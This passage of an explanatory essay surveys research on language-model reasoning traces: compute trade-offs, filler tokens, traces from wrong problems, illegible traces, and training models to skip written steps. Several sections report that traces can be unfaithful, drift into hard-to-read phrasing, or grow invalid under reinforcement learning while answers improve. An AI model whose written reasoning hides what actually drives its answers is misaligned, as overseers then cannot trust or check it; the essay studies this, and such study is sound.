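GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was close to a test of the crutch view. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and OpenAI did not use reinforcement learning to train it to produce long traces. Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of 4 to 5 trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a million output tokens cost $150, three times the price of GPT-6 Astra today.

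OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at high effort. The scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Content | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| GPQA | PhD-level science | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
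| MMMLU | Questions in many languages | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Freelance programming jobs | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

Increasing scale improved every score. GPT-4.5 scored far higher than o3-mini on factual questions, as one would expect of a larger model, and on the freelance jobs. But it still scored far lower on competition mathematics than o3-mini, which was much smaller but had learned to reason at length.

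The type of curve Epoch AI uses can give a rough estimate of how much more training compute GPT-4.5 would have needed to match o3-mini. On a simple S-curve from 0% to 100%, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On the AIME, this logarithm was 1.7 higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o, and another 2.5 higher for o3-mini. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4o's training compute, matching o3-mini would take about 27 times as much as GPT-4.5 used. On GPQA, the same calculation gives about four times as much. Two models are too few to fit a reliable curve, but the difference between the tests agrees with Epoch AI's finding that reasoning is equivalent to a larger increase in training compute on mathematics than on science questions.

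GPT-4.5 was a test of scale without trained reasoning. OpenAI said that the model "doesn’t think before it responds", meaning that it wrote no separate reasoning trace, but it could still write out steps in its answers. Those steps probably helped it score 36.7% on the AIME, so it would presumably have scored lower if it had been forced to answer without them.

Larger models may still be worth the money. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow argues that reinforcement learning works much better on models that have already had more training. OpenAI also described GPT-4.5 as a better foundation for future reasoning models. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI then beat GPT-4.5 with less computation by training a smaller model, its next flagship GPT-5, to reason. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model given $20 million of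 training on text and $2 million of further training, mostly in reasoning, performs as well as one given $200 million and $2 million. These amounts exclude the cost of experiments. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose the smaller model partly because it was short of time, and Epoch AI expected later models to be larger again.

### Equal budgets

A fair comparison has to count the compute used for both training and answering. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using competition problems from MATH. A Google model, PaLM 2-S*, either revised its solutions repeatedly or produced many candidates and chose among them with a verifier, a model trained to judge whether each step is right. The other model had about 14 times as many parameters and wrote one solution per problem.

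Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, and producing *d* tokens takes about 2*Nd*. A model *M* times as large, trained on the same text, costs *M* times as much both to train and to run. If a developer keeps the smaller model and spends the difference on inference, that model can use

*M* + 3(*M* − 1)*D*/*d*

times as much inference compute as it otherwise would. For *M* = 14, Snell and colleagues' three cases work out as follows:

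| Tokens produced in use, relative to tokens trained on (*d*/*D*) | Inference the smaller model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times as much |
| 0.79 | 63 times as much |
| 22 | 16 times as much |

If a smaller model will answer few questions, the compute saved by not training the larger model lets it think about each one for a very long time. With heavy use, that saving is spread over many questions, so each one gets little beyond the 14-fold saving in compute per token.

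Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the smaller model solved them. On easy and medium problems, extra inference usually helped more than extra parameters, especially when the model was used lightly. The larger model was usually better on the hardest problems or with heavy use. Extra inference helped very little on problems that the smaller model almost never solved.

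That last finding no longer holds in general. PaLM 2-S* had not been trained with reinforcement learning to produce long traces, and revising a badly wrong solution rarely fixes it. Current reasoning models gain most from longer thinking on very hard problems, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results in competition mathematics show. The accounting still applies, and it gives the crutch view some support, because a popular chatbot produces so many tokens that its developer has good reason to pay for training that shortens its answers.

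Later work found that extra inference could make up for even larger differences in model size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model, given extra inference and a verifier, beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, and that a 3-billion-parameter model beat the same larger model on both MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. The best method depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, also warns that such gains are not guaranteed.

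Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied how best to train a model that will make many attempts at each problem. One pass of a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 70 passes of a 1-billion-parameter model. If the small model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 70 will succeed 97% of the time. Roberts and colleagues fitted curves to 106 models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. All their models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. They also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, the same lenient measure as in the NoThinking experiment.

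The larger models in these experiments could also write out solutions, so the experiments measure the benefit of writing more. They show that a small model can match a much larger one by writing more, but they don't show how large a model must be to answer without writing. Counting successes over many attempts also provides little evidence about serial depth, because the attempts can run in parallel.

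### Ten thousand agents

The most striking use of long inference so far is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, published on 8 September 2026. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together as agents, found the proof in 88 hours.

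OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the work involved about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. That is about 13 million tokens per agent, or 41 per second for 88 hours. A related result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

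OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

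Snell and colleagues' formula shows why a company would spend its money this way. If the model had trained on 30 trillion tokens, training one 14 times as large on the same text would take as much extra computation as about 9,000 searches of this size, counting only output tokens. For a problem that needs solving once, a long search costs far less than training a larger model, even if the larger model could solve it without the search.

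The result doesn't isolate the effect of inference. The model was also "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and OpenAI switched to a further trained version during the work. The agents could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's researchers assigned different versions of the problem to different groups and used its Codex tool to pass useful findings between them. Nobody has reported how a single agent, or an older model with the same number of tokens, would have done. Still, OpenAI, which has perhaps the strongest model in the world, solved its hardest problem by having that model write an enormous amount.

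### Fewer tokens for the same score

On ordinary tasks, some new models write less than their rivals or predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Both scored 53 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task at maximum effort and Fable used 78,000. On programming tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and scored seven points higher on the Coding Agent Index.

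The decline has been uneven. In July, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol used 15,000 tokens per task, only slightly fewer than GPT-5.5's 16,000. Those figures come from an older version of the index, so they can't be compared with the September figures. Other models have used more tokens than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 used about 58 million tokens on the full set of tests, twice as many as Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

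The GPT-5.6 family is a current example of the trade-off between model size and reasoning. Luna, its cheapest and presumably smallest model, scored 51 on the July index at maximum effort. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* lists the same score for Sol, the flagship, at low effort. A better model can therefore replace a good deal of reasoning, though Sol's tokens cost five times as much as Luna's. But even at low effort, Sol does some reasoning, and at maximum effort it scored 59.

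Someone who holds the crutch view could see these figures as a sign that written reasoning is starting to disappear. If each new model needs a third as many tokens as the last, traces will soon be very short. And if models do more of the reasoning within each pass, they should need fewer written steps, just as a practised person skips lines in a calculation.

But a model can also save tokens by dropping steps that don't help. Long traces contain much repetition, dead ends and checks of results that were already right. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 "to get more useful work from every token", and DeepSeek shortens traces by penalising length during training. Such training can remove waste without reducing the number of steps a problem requires. In the parity experiments described earlier, for example, small transformers could leave out many of the intermediate results, but there was a limit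 to how many.

Writing less may also make the work worse. On a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra's rating was about 45 Elo points lower. Artificial Analysis doesn't establish that taking fewer turns caused the lower rating.

The speed of the drop in token use suggests that better use of steps explains most of it. Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra two months apart. If the single-pass horizon doubles every nine to twelve months, it grows by only 12% to 17% in that time, far too little to explain a two-thirds cut in tokens on programming tasks. A single new model can run ahead of the trend, though, and Astra's unusual architecture may let it do more between tokens. A matching rise in the accuracy of forced answers would be evidence for the crutch view, but token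 counts alone don't measure that accuracy. Astra still uses 27,000 tokens per task, roughly the number of words in a short book.

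## Whether the trace must make sense to people

Current models write thousands of words before they answer, but the meaning of those words may matter less than it seems. Some researchers think that these traces only imitate human thinking, and that models may benefit mainly from having more tokens to work with, whatever the tokens are.

Three properties of a trace are easy to mix up. A trace is readable if a person can follow it, valid if each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and useful if the model gives more right answers with it than without it. When Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 and wrote that 558 + 4340 = 4858, the line was readable but invalid. The bare numbers "558 4340" would be hard for a person to follow, but they could help a model that only has to add them. Even a readable, valid trace isn't useful if the model would have given the right answer without it.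 So evidence that traces are often invalid or hard to read doesn't show that their content is useless.

### Dots in place of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers to solve a puzzle using rows of dots in place of reasoning steps. The task is to decide whether any three codes in a list add up to zero when only the last digit of each column's sum counts. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three codes do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. With 12 codes of three digits each, a four-layer model got every answer right after a row of dots. Without the dots, it got 66% right, which is close to guessing.

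Dots help here because the work divides into independent parts. Twelve codes make 66 pairs. The model can add the two codes of a different pair at each dot, all in the same layer, and check in the next layer whether a third code cancels the sum. It then only has to look for a dot where this happened. The dots carry no information as text, but they give the model more places to compute. They add no serial depth, so the theorem on padding implies that the model still can't solve anything outside TC<sup>0</sup>.

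To learn to use the dots, the models also had to be trained on worked traces whose steps didn't depend on one another. When Pfau and colleagues trained them only on sequences with dots, accuracy was about 71%, no better than with immediate answers. When later steps in the training traces depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning, the models made little or no use of the dots.

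Commercial models of 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from filler tokens on ordinary benchmarks. By late 2025 some leading models did, without special training. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, each of which they had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the problem was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well, and so did repeating the problem five times. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not improve.

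A reader of the post objected that the extra tokens might not give the model room to compute. Models react to small details of a prompt, and the longer prompt might just suggest that people expect a correct answer. Greenblatt tested this by saying in the prompt that the count would be included and then leaving it out. Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, about the same as with no filler. It scored 50.4% with the count but no explanation of it. This is good evidence that the tokens themselves made the difference, at least for this model.

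Counting provided only about an eighth of the gain from a real reasoning trace. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

Filler helps more on some other tasks. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave two open-weight models problems such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" (The answer is 164.) Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On sums of two remembered facts, the gains were only about three and eight points.

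Brauer and colleagues also examined what the models computed at the filler positions by converting hidden states into the tokens they would predict. On sums of two facts, the first fact appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones and the total just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, both facts were present but the total was missing. They then copied the stored states at the filler positions from one question into another. On sums with one remembered fact, the model answered the second question with the first question's answer 13% of the time, so the computation at those positions affects the answer even though the text there is meaningless.

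When the model solved the equations with filler tokens, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to spread a single pass over more positions, while a written step lets the next pass start from a finished result. Meaningless tokens can therefore help a model somewhat, but these experiments give no reason to think the rest of a trace's benefit works the same way.

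### Traces from the wrong problem

Another way to test whether meaning matters is to train a model on traces that look right but belong to other problems. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics*, using models of about 380 million parameters that had to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The correct traces listed every cell considered by A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly extends the most promising partial route. One group of models learned from these traces followed by the routes, a second from the same mazes and routes but with each trace taken from a different maze, and a third from the routes alone.

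Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar comparison on artificial school mathematics with even smaller models. A typical problem describes how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many organs of each type a manatee has, then asks for the number of organs per marsh. The training problems took up to 15 operations to solve. The two experiments gave opposite results (percentage of right answers):

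| Traces used in training | Mazes | Mathematics, 1–15 operations | Mathematics, 15 operations | Mathematics, 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| From other problems | 83.3 | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

In the mazes, irrelevant traces worked slightly better than correct ones, and both worked far better than no traces. On an unfamiliar, cave-like type of maze, the model trained on irrelevant traces solved 11.7%, while the model trained on correct traces solved none. In mathematics, irrelevant traces were worse than no traces. Always answering zero would have scored about 15%, so only the correct traces helped much on long problems.

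The difference may come from the tasks. A trace from another maze contains no information about the current one, but it gives the model many extra positions, as filler does, and in theory padding helps with route finding. The extra text may also have taught the model how the cells of a grid connect. In addition, the answer to a maze is itself a list of moves, so every model in the comparison wrote out the route step by step. The answer to one of the mathematics problems is a single number at the end of a chain of operations, and a trace about other quantities can't contain the intermediate results. This explanation fits both experiments, but it is a conjecture. Training a maze model on rows of dots would be a good test.

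Both groups also used programs to check the traces of models that had seen only correct ones. On familiar problems, nearly all right answers came with valid traces in mathematics and in mazes without loops, compared with only 81% in mazes with loops. On mathematics problems with 23 operations, well beyond the training range, 31.6% of the right answers followed an invalid trace. In almost half of these cases, the trace broke the required format. In most of the others, a step used the wrong quantity, which can be harmless. For example, if a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, a step that uses the number of manatees in place of the number of glands per manatee still gives the right total, but the checker rejects it.

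The maze checker is also strict, since one wrong operation makes a trace invalid. A trace of 4,000 tokens contains about 800 operations, so a model that gets 99.9% of them right will write a valid trace only 45% of the time. On mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, longer than any in training, 52% of the traces followed by correct routes were valid. Occasional slips could explain that rate even if the model did not ignore its trace.

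Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between right answers and valid traces, because it usually rewards only the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues applied it to a model trained on correct traces for mazes with loops. The model's accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81% to 43%.

Trace length was also an unreliable sign of difficulty. Harder mazes led to longer traces only when they resembled the training mazes. This may be a weakness of small models, since in tests by Tomlinson and colleagues, the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

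Puduppully and colleagues then scrambled the beginning of each training trace. With the first 10% of sentences scrambled, about a fifth of the tokens, the model solved 83.9% of the 20-operation problems, as many as with clean traces, although none of its traces was valid. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, it solved 43.5%, still far more than with no trace. The scrambled part kept all its names and numbers, which the model may have been able to use despite the scrambling.

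Other work suggests that intermediate results matter more than the sentences around them. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, deleted everything except numbers and symbols from traces for multiplication and similar tasks, and accuracy hardly changed. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes more generally that the tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, so someone who reads them as English may misunderstand what they do. The tokens still have to carry the right state, which is why a trace for the wrong mathematics problem doesn't help.

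### Cutting and scrambling real traces

The models in most of these experiments were small and could do only one task. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested five general reasoning models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They cut each trace off at every tenth of its length, closed the reasoning section and took the next token as the model's forced answer.

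With no trace, the models got between 31% and 50% of the questions right, depending on the model and benchmark. With a full trace, they got between 49% and 79%. Ballon and colleagues then replaced the trace with other text of the same length:

| Text in place of the trace | Change from having no trace, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
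| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own trace with its tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Length alone and text that merely looks like reasoning explain very little of the gain here. A trace from another question often made results worse, perhaps because it tends to end by favouring an option that is wrong for the current question. Traces with their words scrambled kept some of the benefit, so the right words help a little even out of order.

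A full trace has usually named an answer by the end, so the model may only have to copy a letter rather than use the reasoning. Accuracy did rise fastest over the last 40% of the trace. But the model first had to reach that answer, and on many questions it couldn't do so when forced to answer immediately. Reasoning also did harm on 7% to 11% of the GPQA questions, where a model that was right without a trace was wrong after a full one.

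These results are compatible with the maze experiment because the two studies intervened at different times. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on irrelevant traces from the start, so those models could learn to solve problems without relevant ones. Ballon and colleagues gave irrelevant traces to models that had already learned to use relevant ones. A model can depend on meaningful traces after ordinary training even if it could have learned to solve problems without them.

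For open-ended work, such as an unsolved mathematics problem or a large program, the results from general models are probably the better guide. A general model has learned from human text, where the words of an argument help to predict what comes next. Open-ended problems also tend to require steps that depend on earlier results, and Pfau and colleagues' models failed to do such steps with dots in place of written reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their small models to leading ones. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results from Qwen3-8B, a pretrained general model, but only after training it on the same mazes.

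The evidence from general models is also limited, because the tests used multiple-choice exams rather than open-ended questions, and all five models were open-weight. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the strongest closed models because the companies hide the raw traces.

### Traces that people find hard to read

A trace with relevant content may still be hard to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) trained four models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. It compared training on raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, short summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and correct traces built by a program from the relevant facts. The raw R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The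 program's correct traces did worse than the summaries and explanations.

Groups of 25 people then rated each kind of trace on a five-point scale. They rated how well they could follow and anticipate the reasoning at about 3.4 for the raw R1 traces and between 4.5 and 4.9 for the program's traces. They also found the R1 traces much more tiring.

So the traces that people liked least were the best training material. But the R1 traces were also the wordiest, and the summaries had to be under 100 words, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of readability from the effects of length and detail. People also could read the R1 traces, though they found them tedious, and the rating of 3.4 is above the middle of the scale.

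*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, published in October 2025 by a researcher who writes as Jozdien, made a stronger claim. GPT-4o graded traces for illegibility, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. R1's traces on GPQA questions averaged 4.30, and 29% scored 7 or more. Some were complete gibberish. If a leading model could reason well in gibberish, readable words would be unnecessary.

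The result for R1 did not replicate. Jozdien had run the model through an outside hosting company. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but a different host. The average illegibility score fell to 2.28, and no trace scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29%. On the questions whose original traces had been least legible, it fell from 78% to 48%. The gibberish probably came from the first host setting the model up badly.

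Jozdien found this convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but still found other results interesting. One was that when the same model answered the same question many times, legible traces were hardly more likely to lead to the right answer than illegible ones. Jozdien pointed out that gibberish could help a model somewhat even if clear text would help it more. nostalgebraist doubted this but had not tested it.

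OpenAI's o3 is a better example of a model whose own traces became strange. A commenter on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from one of them. The commenter doubts that such phrases are a compact private code, because an efficient code wouldn't repeat a word several times in a row. Instead, the commenter thinks o3's habits slowly drifted because nothing in its training rewarded it for writing like a person. The filler experiments suggest that repeated words might also give the model extra room to compute. To decide between these explanations, someone with access to the raw traces would have to remove the odd phrases and see whether the answers got worse.

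### Retrieval or reasoning

Much of the evidence against taking traces at face value comes from one group, led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University. Its members ran the maze and readability studies and took part in the mathematics one. Their position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), accepts that traces improve performance but objects to presenting them as a view of the model's thinking. It leaves aside how they help the model.

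One of the paper's examples is the word "aha", which DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes in the middle of a trace. A person who says "aha" has just had a sudden change of mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that in the model, the next pass differs from the one before only in having one more token of input. This is a good reason not to treat the word as a sign of insight, but it gives little reason to dismiss the content of traces in general. When a model multiplies 62 by 79, the intermediate result 4340 also reaches the next pass only as added input, and the right total depends on it.

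In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati offered the working hypothesis that the models instead do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his account, the trace adds text to the model's input that makes the model more likely to produce something resembling the solutions in its training data. He also argues that writing an accurate step-by-step account of a solution should be harder for a language model than guessing the answer.

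This would explain why a scrambled trace still helps a little, since related words can prompt a memory in any order. It is less convincing for a task like tracking five cups, because no stored text contains the final order for a new series of swaps. A model could retrieve the method, but it would still have to carry out the swaps, and Li and colleagues' small transformers couldn't do that reliably without a trace.

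In Quanta, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute summed up the evidence in three points: written reasoning improves results, the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and much of the text is unnecessary. The first point has strong support. For the third, the magazine cites a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps in traces for mathematics problems had minimal effect on the answer, so the other 40% to 70% had more than a minimal effect. The second point is about faithfulness, which is different from usefulness because a trace can improve a model's answers and still leave out what determined them.

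Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this criticism. He said "the model is reasoning like a human would" when asked how OpenAI's model had solved the unit distance problem. He called Apple's puzzle results wrong, blamed them on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem.

The proof shows that a model can produce a long, valid argument about a previously unsolved problem, which is hard to call retrieval unless the term is defined very broadly. It doesn't show that the raw trace was valid or humanlike, because OpenAI published only a rewritten summary. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to study what the models can do than to argue about how they do it. But Mitchell wants models to reach right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in subjects where no program can check their answers.

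### Whether human language is the best medium

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, object to humanlike reasoning for a different reason. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that a model that writes to itself can in principle carry out any computation, but they think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for it. A model might do better with its own symbols, or with continuous numbers instead of words.

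Silver and Sutton also warn that a model trained to copy human reasoning will copy human mistakes. One trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. One trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics, without quantum theory. They argue that to improve on human reasoning, a model has to act in the world, make predictions and learn from the results.

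This makes it plausible that a better medium exists, but developers would need a way to train models to use it. Human text provides millions of examples of how to solve problems, and no similar collection exists in any invented language. Reinforcement learning has caused some drift from ordinary writing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese in its traces, though combining two human languages does not yet create a new medium.

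Sutton's earlier essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He names learning and search as two methods that keep improving as computing power grows. A model is searching when it tries one approach in its trace, finds a mistake and tries another. Sutton's argument is therefore a reason to let models take many steps, even as they grow larger, without making them reason in human ways.

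## Training a model to skip the steps

A model might need written steps only while it is learning, much as someone who learns to multiply on paper may later do small products in their head. This is possible because training can miss a calculation that a network is able to represent, meaning that some setting of the network's parameters would carry it out. Training searches for that setting by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments meant to reduce the model's errors on the training examples. The theorems about serial depth limit only what a network can represent. Even if a network could solve a problem in a single pass, ordinary training may never produce one that does.

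### Deleting the trace a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, introduced a method called stepwise internalisation:

1. Train a model on problems that include the full written steps and the answer.
2. Delete the first few tokens of every trace, and train the model to write what is left.
3. Repeat until the examples contain only questions and answers.

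Deng and colleagues wrote numbers with the units digit first, so 12 × 34 = 408 becomes 2 1 × 4 3 = 8 0 4. The full trace contains the partial products 48 and 360:

| Stage | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Full trace | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| One token deleted | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| Three tokens deleted | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| Five tokens deleted | 3 = 8 0 4 |
| Whole trace deleted | 8 0 4 |

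Each deletion changes the task abruptly, and accuracy can collapse. On seven-digit numbers, accuracy briefly fell to zero before recovering. It did not fully recover when Deng and colleagues deleted 16 tokens instead of eight per pass through the training data, or when they deleted from the end of the trace. They suspect that deleting from the end works less well because a model can spread the work of early steps over all the positions in the question, but has only a few positions for the work of the last steps.

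They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, an old 12-layer model with 117 million parameters. Its accuracy on multiplication, in percent, was:

| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise internalisation | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Written steps, also used when answering | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained a model to predict the hidden states of a teacher model that wrote out its steps. The method worked for multiplying four-digit numbers but got only 10% of five-digit products right.

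On nine-digit numbers, the model that had internalised the steps was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them out. With 11 digits, it could not internalise all the steps. When it still wrote some of them, it was more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as writing them all.

Results on the word problems of GSM8K were weaker. Here the model also has to work out which calculation to do (accuracy in percent):

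| Model | Answers only | Stepwise internalisation | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 35 | 44 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 38 | 51 | 68 |

Internalisation helped every model, but each still scored between 9 and 43 points lower than when it wrote out the steps. The gap was no smaller for the larger models. The traces were short, typically about 20 tokens.

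### Why ordinary training gets stuck on multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained even smaller models, with two layers, to multiply four-digit numbers. A model trained with stepwise internalisation got every test problem right. One trained on answers alone got less than 1% right, and a 12-layer model trained the same way did no better. Since two layers are enough to solve the task, the 12-layer model can't have failed for lack of depth.

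The difficulty lies in the middle digits of the product. Each digit depends on several products of single digits and on a carry. For 62 × 79, the calculation goes as follows:

| Digit, from the right | Products to add | Carry from before | Running value | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 × 9 = 18 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Second | 6 × 9 + 2 × 7 = 68 | 1 | 69 | 9 |
| Third | 6 × 7 = 42 | 6 | 48 | 8 |
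| Fourth | None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products of digit pairs, plus a carry that depends on six more. The models trained on answers alone quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third. They never learned the four in between. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, a setting of the model's weights that no small adjustment improves, although a much better one exists. When they changed a digit of the question, the model's predictions for the middle digits often did not change as they should.

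Bai and colleagues then examined what the internalised network computed. In its first layer, each attention head fetches a pair of digits, which lets the network store their product at that position in the text. To produce each digit of the answer, the second layer fetches the stored products required for that digit. The researchers could also read the running value from this model's hidden states far more accurately than from those of the model trained on answers alone.

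The network computes many of the products from the written procedure in parallel and stores them at positions in the text, much as models use filler tokens. It does not carry out the procedure one step per layer, since it has two layers and the written traces for four-digit multiplication in Deng and colleagues' data were 46 tokens long.

To test their explanation, Bai and colleagues trained a new two-layer model without written steps but with the extra task of predicting the running value for each digit from the hidden states. The model reached 99% accuracy. Training therefore had to direct the model to the right intermediate result, and writing it out was only one way to do that. But the researchers had to know in advance which result mattered, which is easy for multiplication and much harder for most questions people ask a language model.

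*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication needs links between distant digits. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each operation involves only neighbouring cells. A model with 321 parameters can then do the whole calculation by repeating a local operation, though it still works step by step. On this view, the distant links come from writing the numbers in a line. Language models read text in a line, so they still face the problem in practice.

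The word "can't" in Bai and colleagues' title is too strong as a general claim. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps by training on a mix of shorter and longer problems. They also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that got 90% of five-digit products right after training on many easy and hard arithmetic problems. Easier problems can apparently guide training in place of worked steps, at least when a task has versions ranging from small to large.

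### Learning parity from answers and from partial results

The theory of why steps help training uses a version of parity in which only some bits count, and the model has to learn which ones from many random strings and their answers. For example, the answer might be 1 if positions 1, 3, 4 and 8 of an eight-bit string contain an odd number of 1s. In the string 10110010, those positions hold 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1.

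When 16 of 30 bits count, there are about 145 million possible sets of positions. A guess that includes 15 of the 16 positions and omits the last agrees with the correct answer on exactly half of all strings, which is no better than a guess with no correct positions. Gradient descent works by following small improvements, and here there are almost none until the whole set is right.

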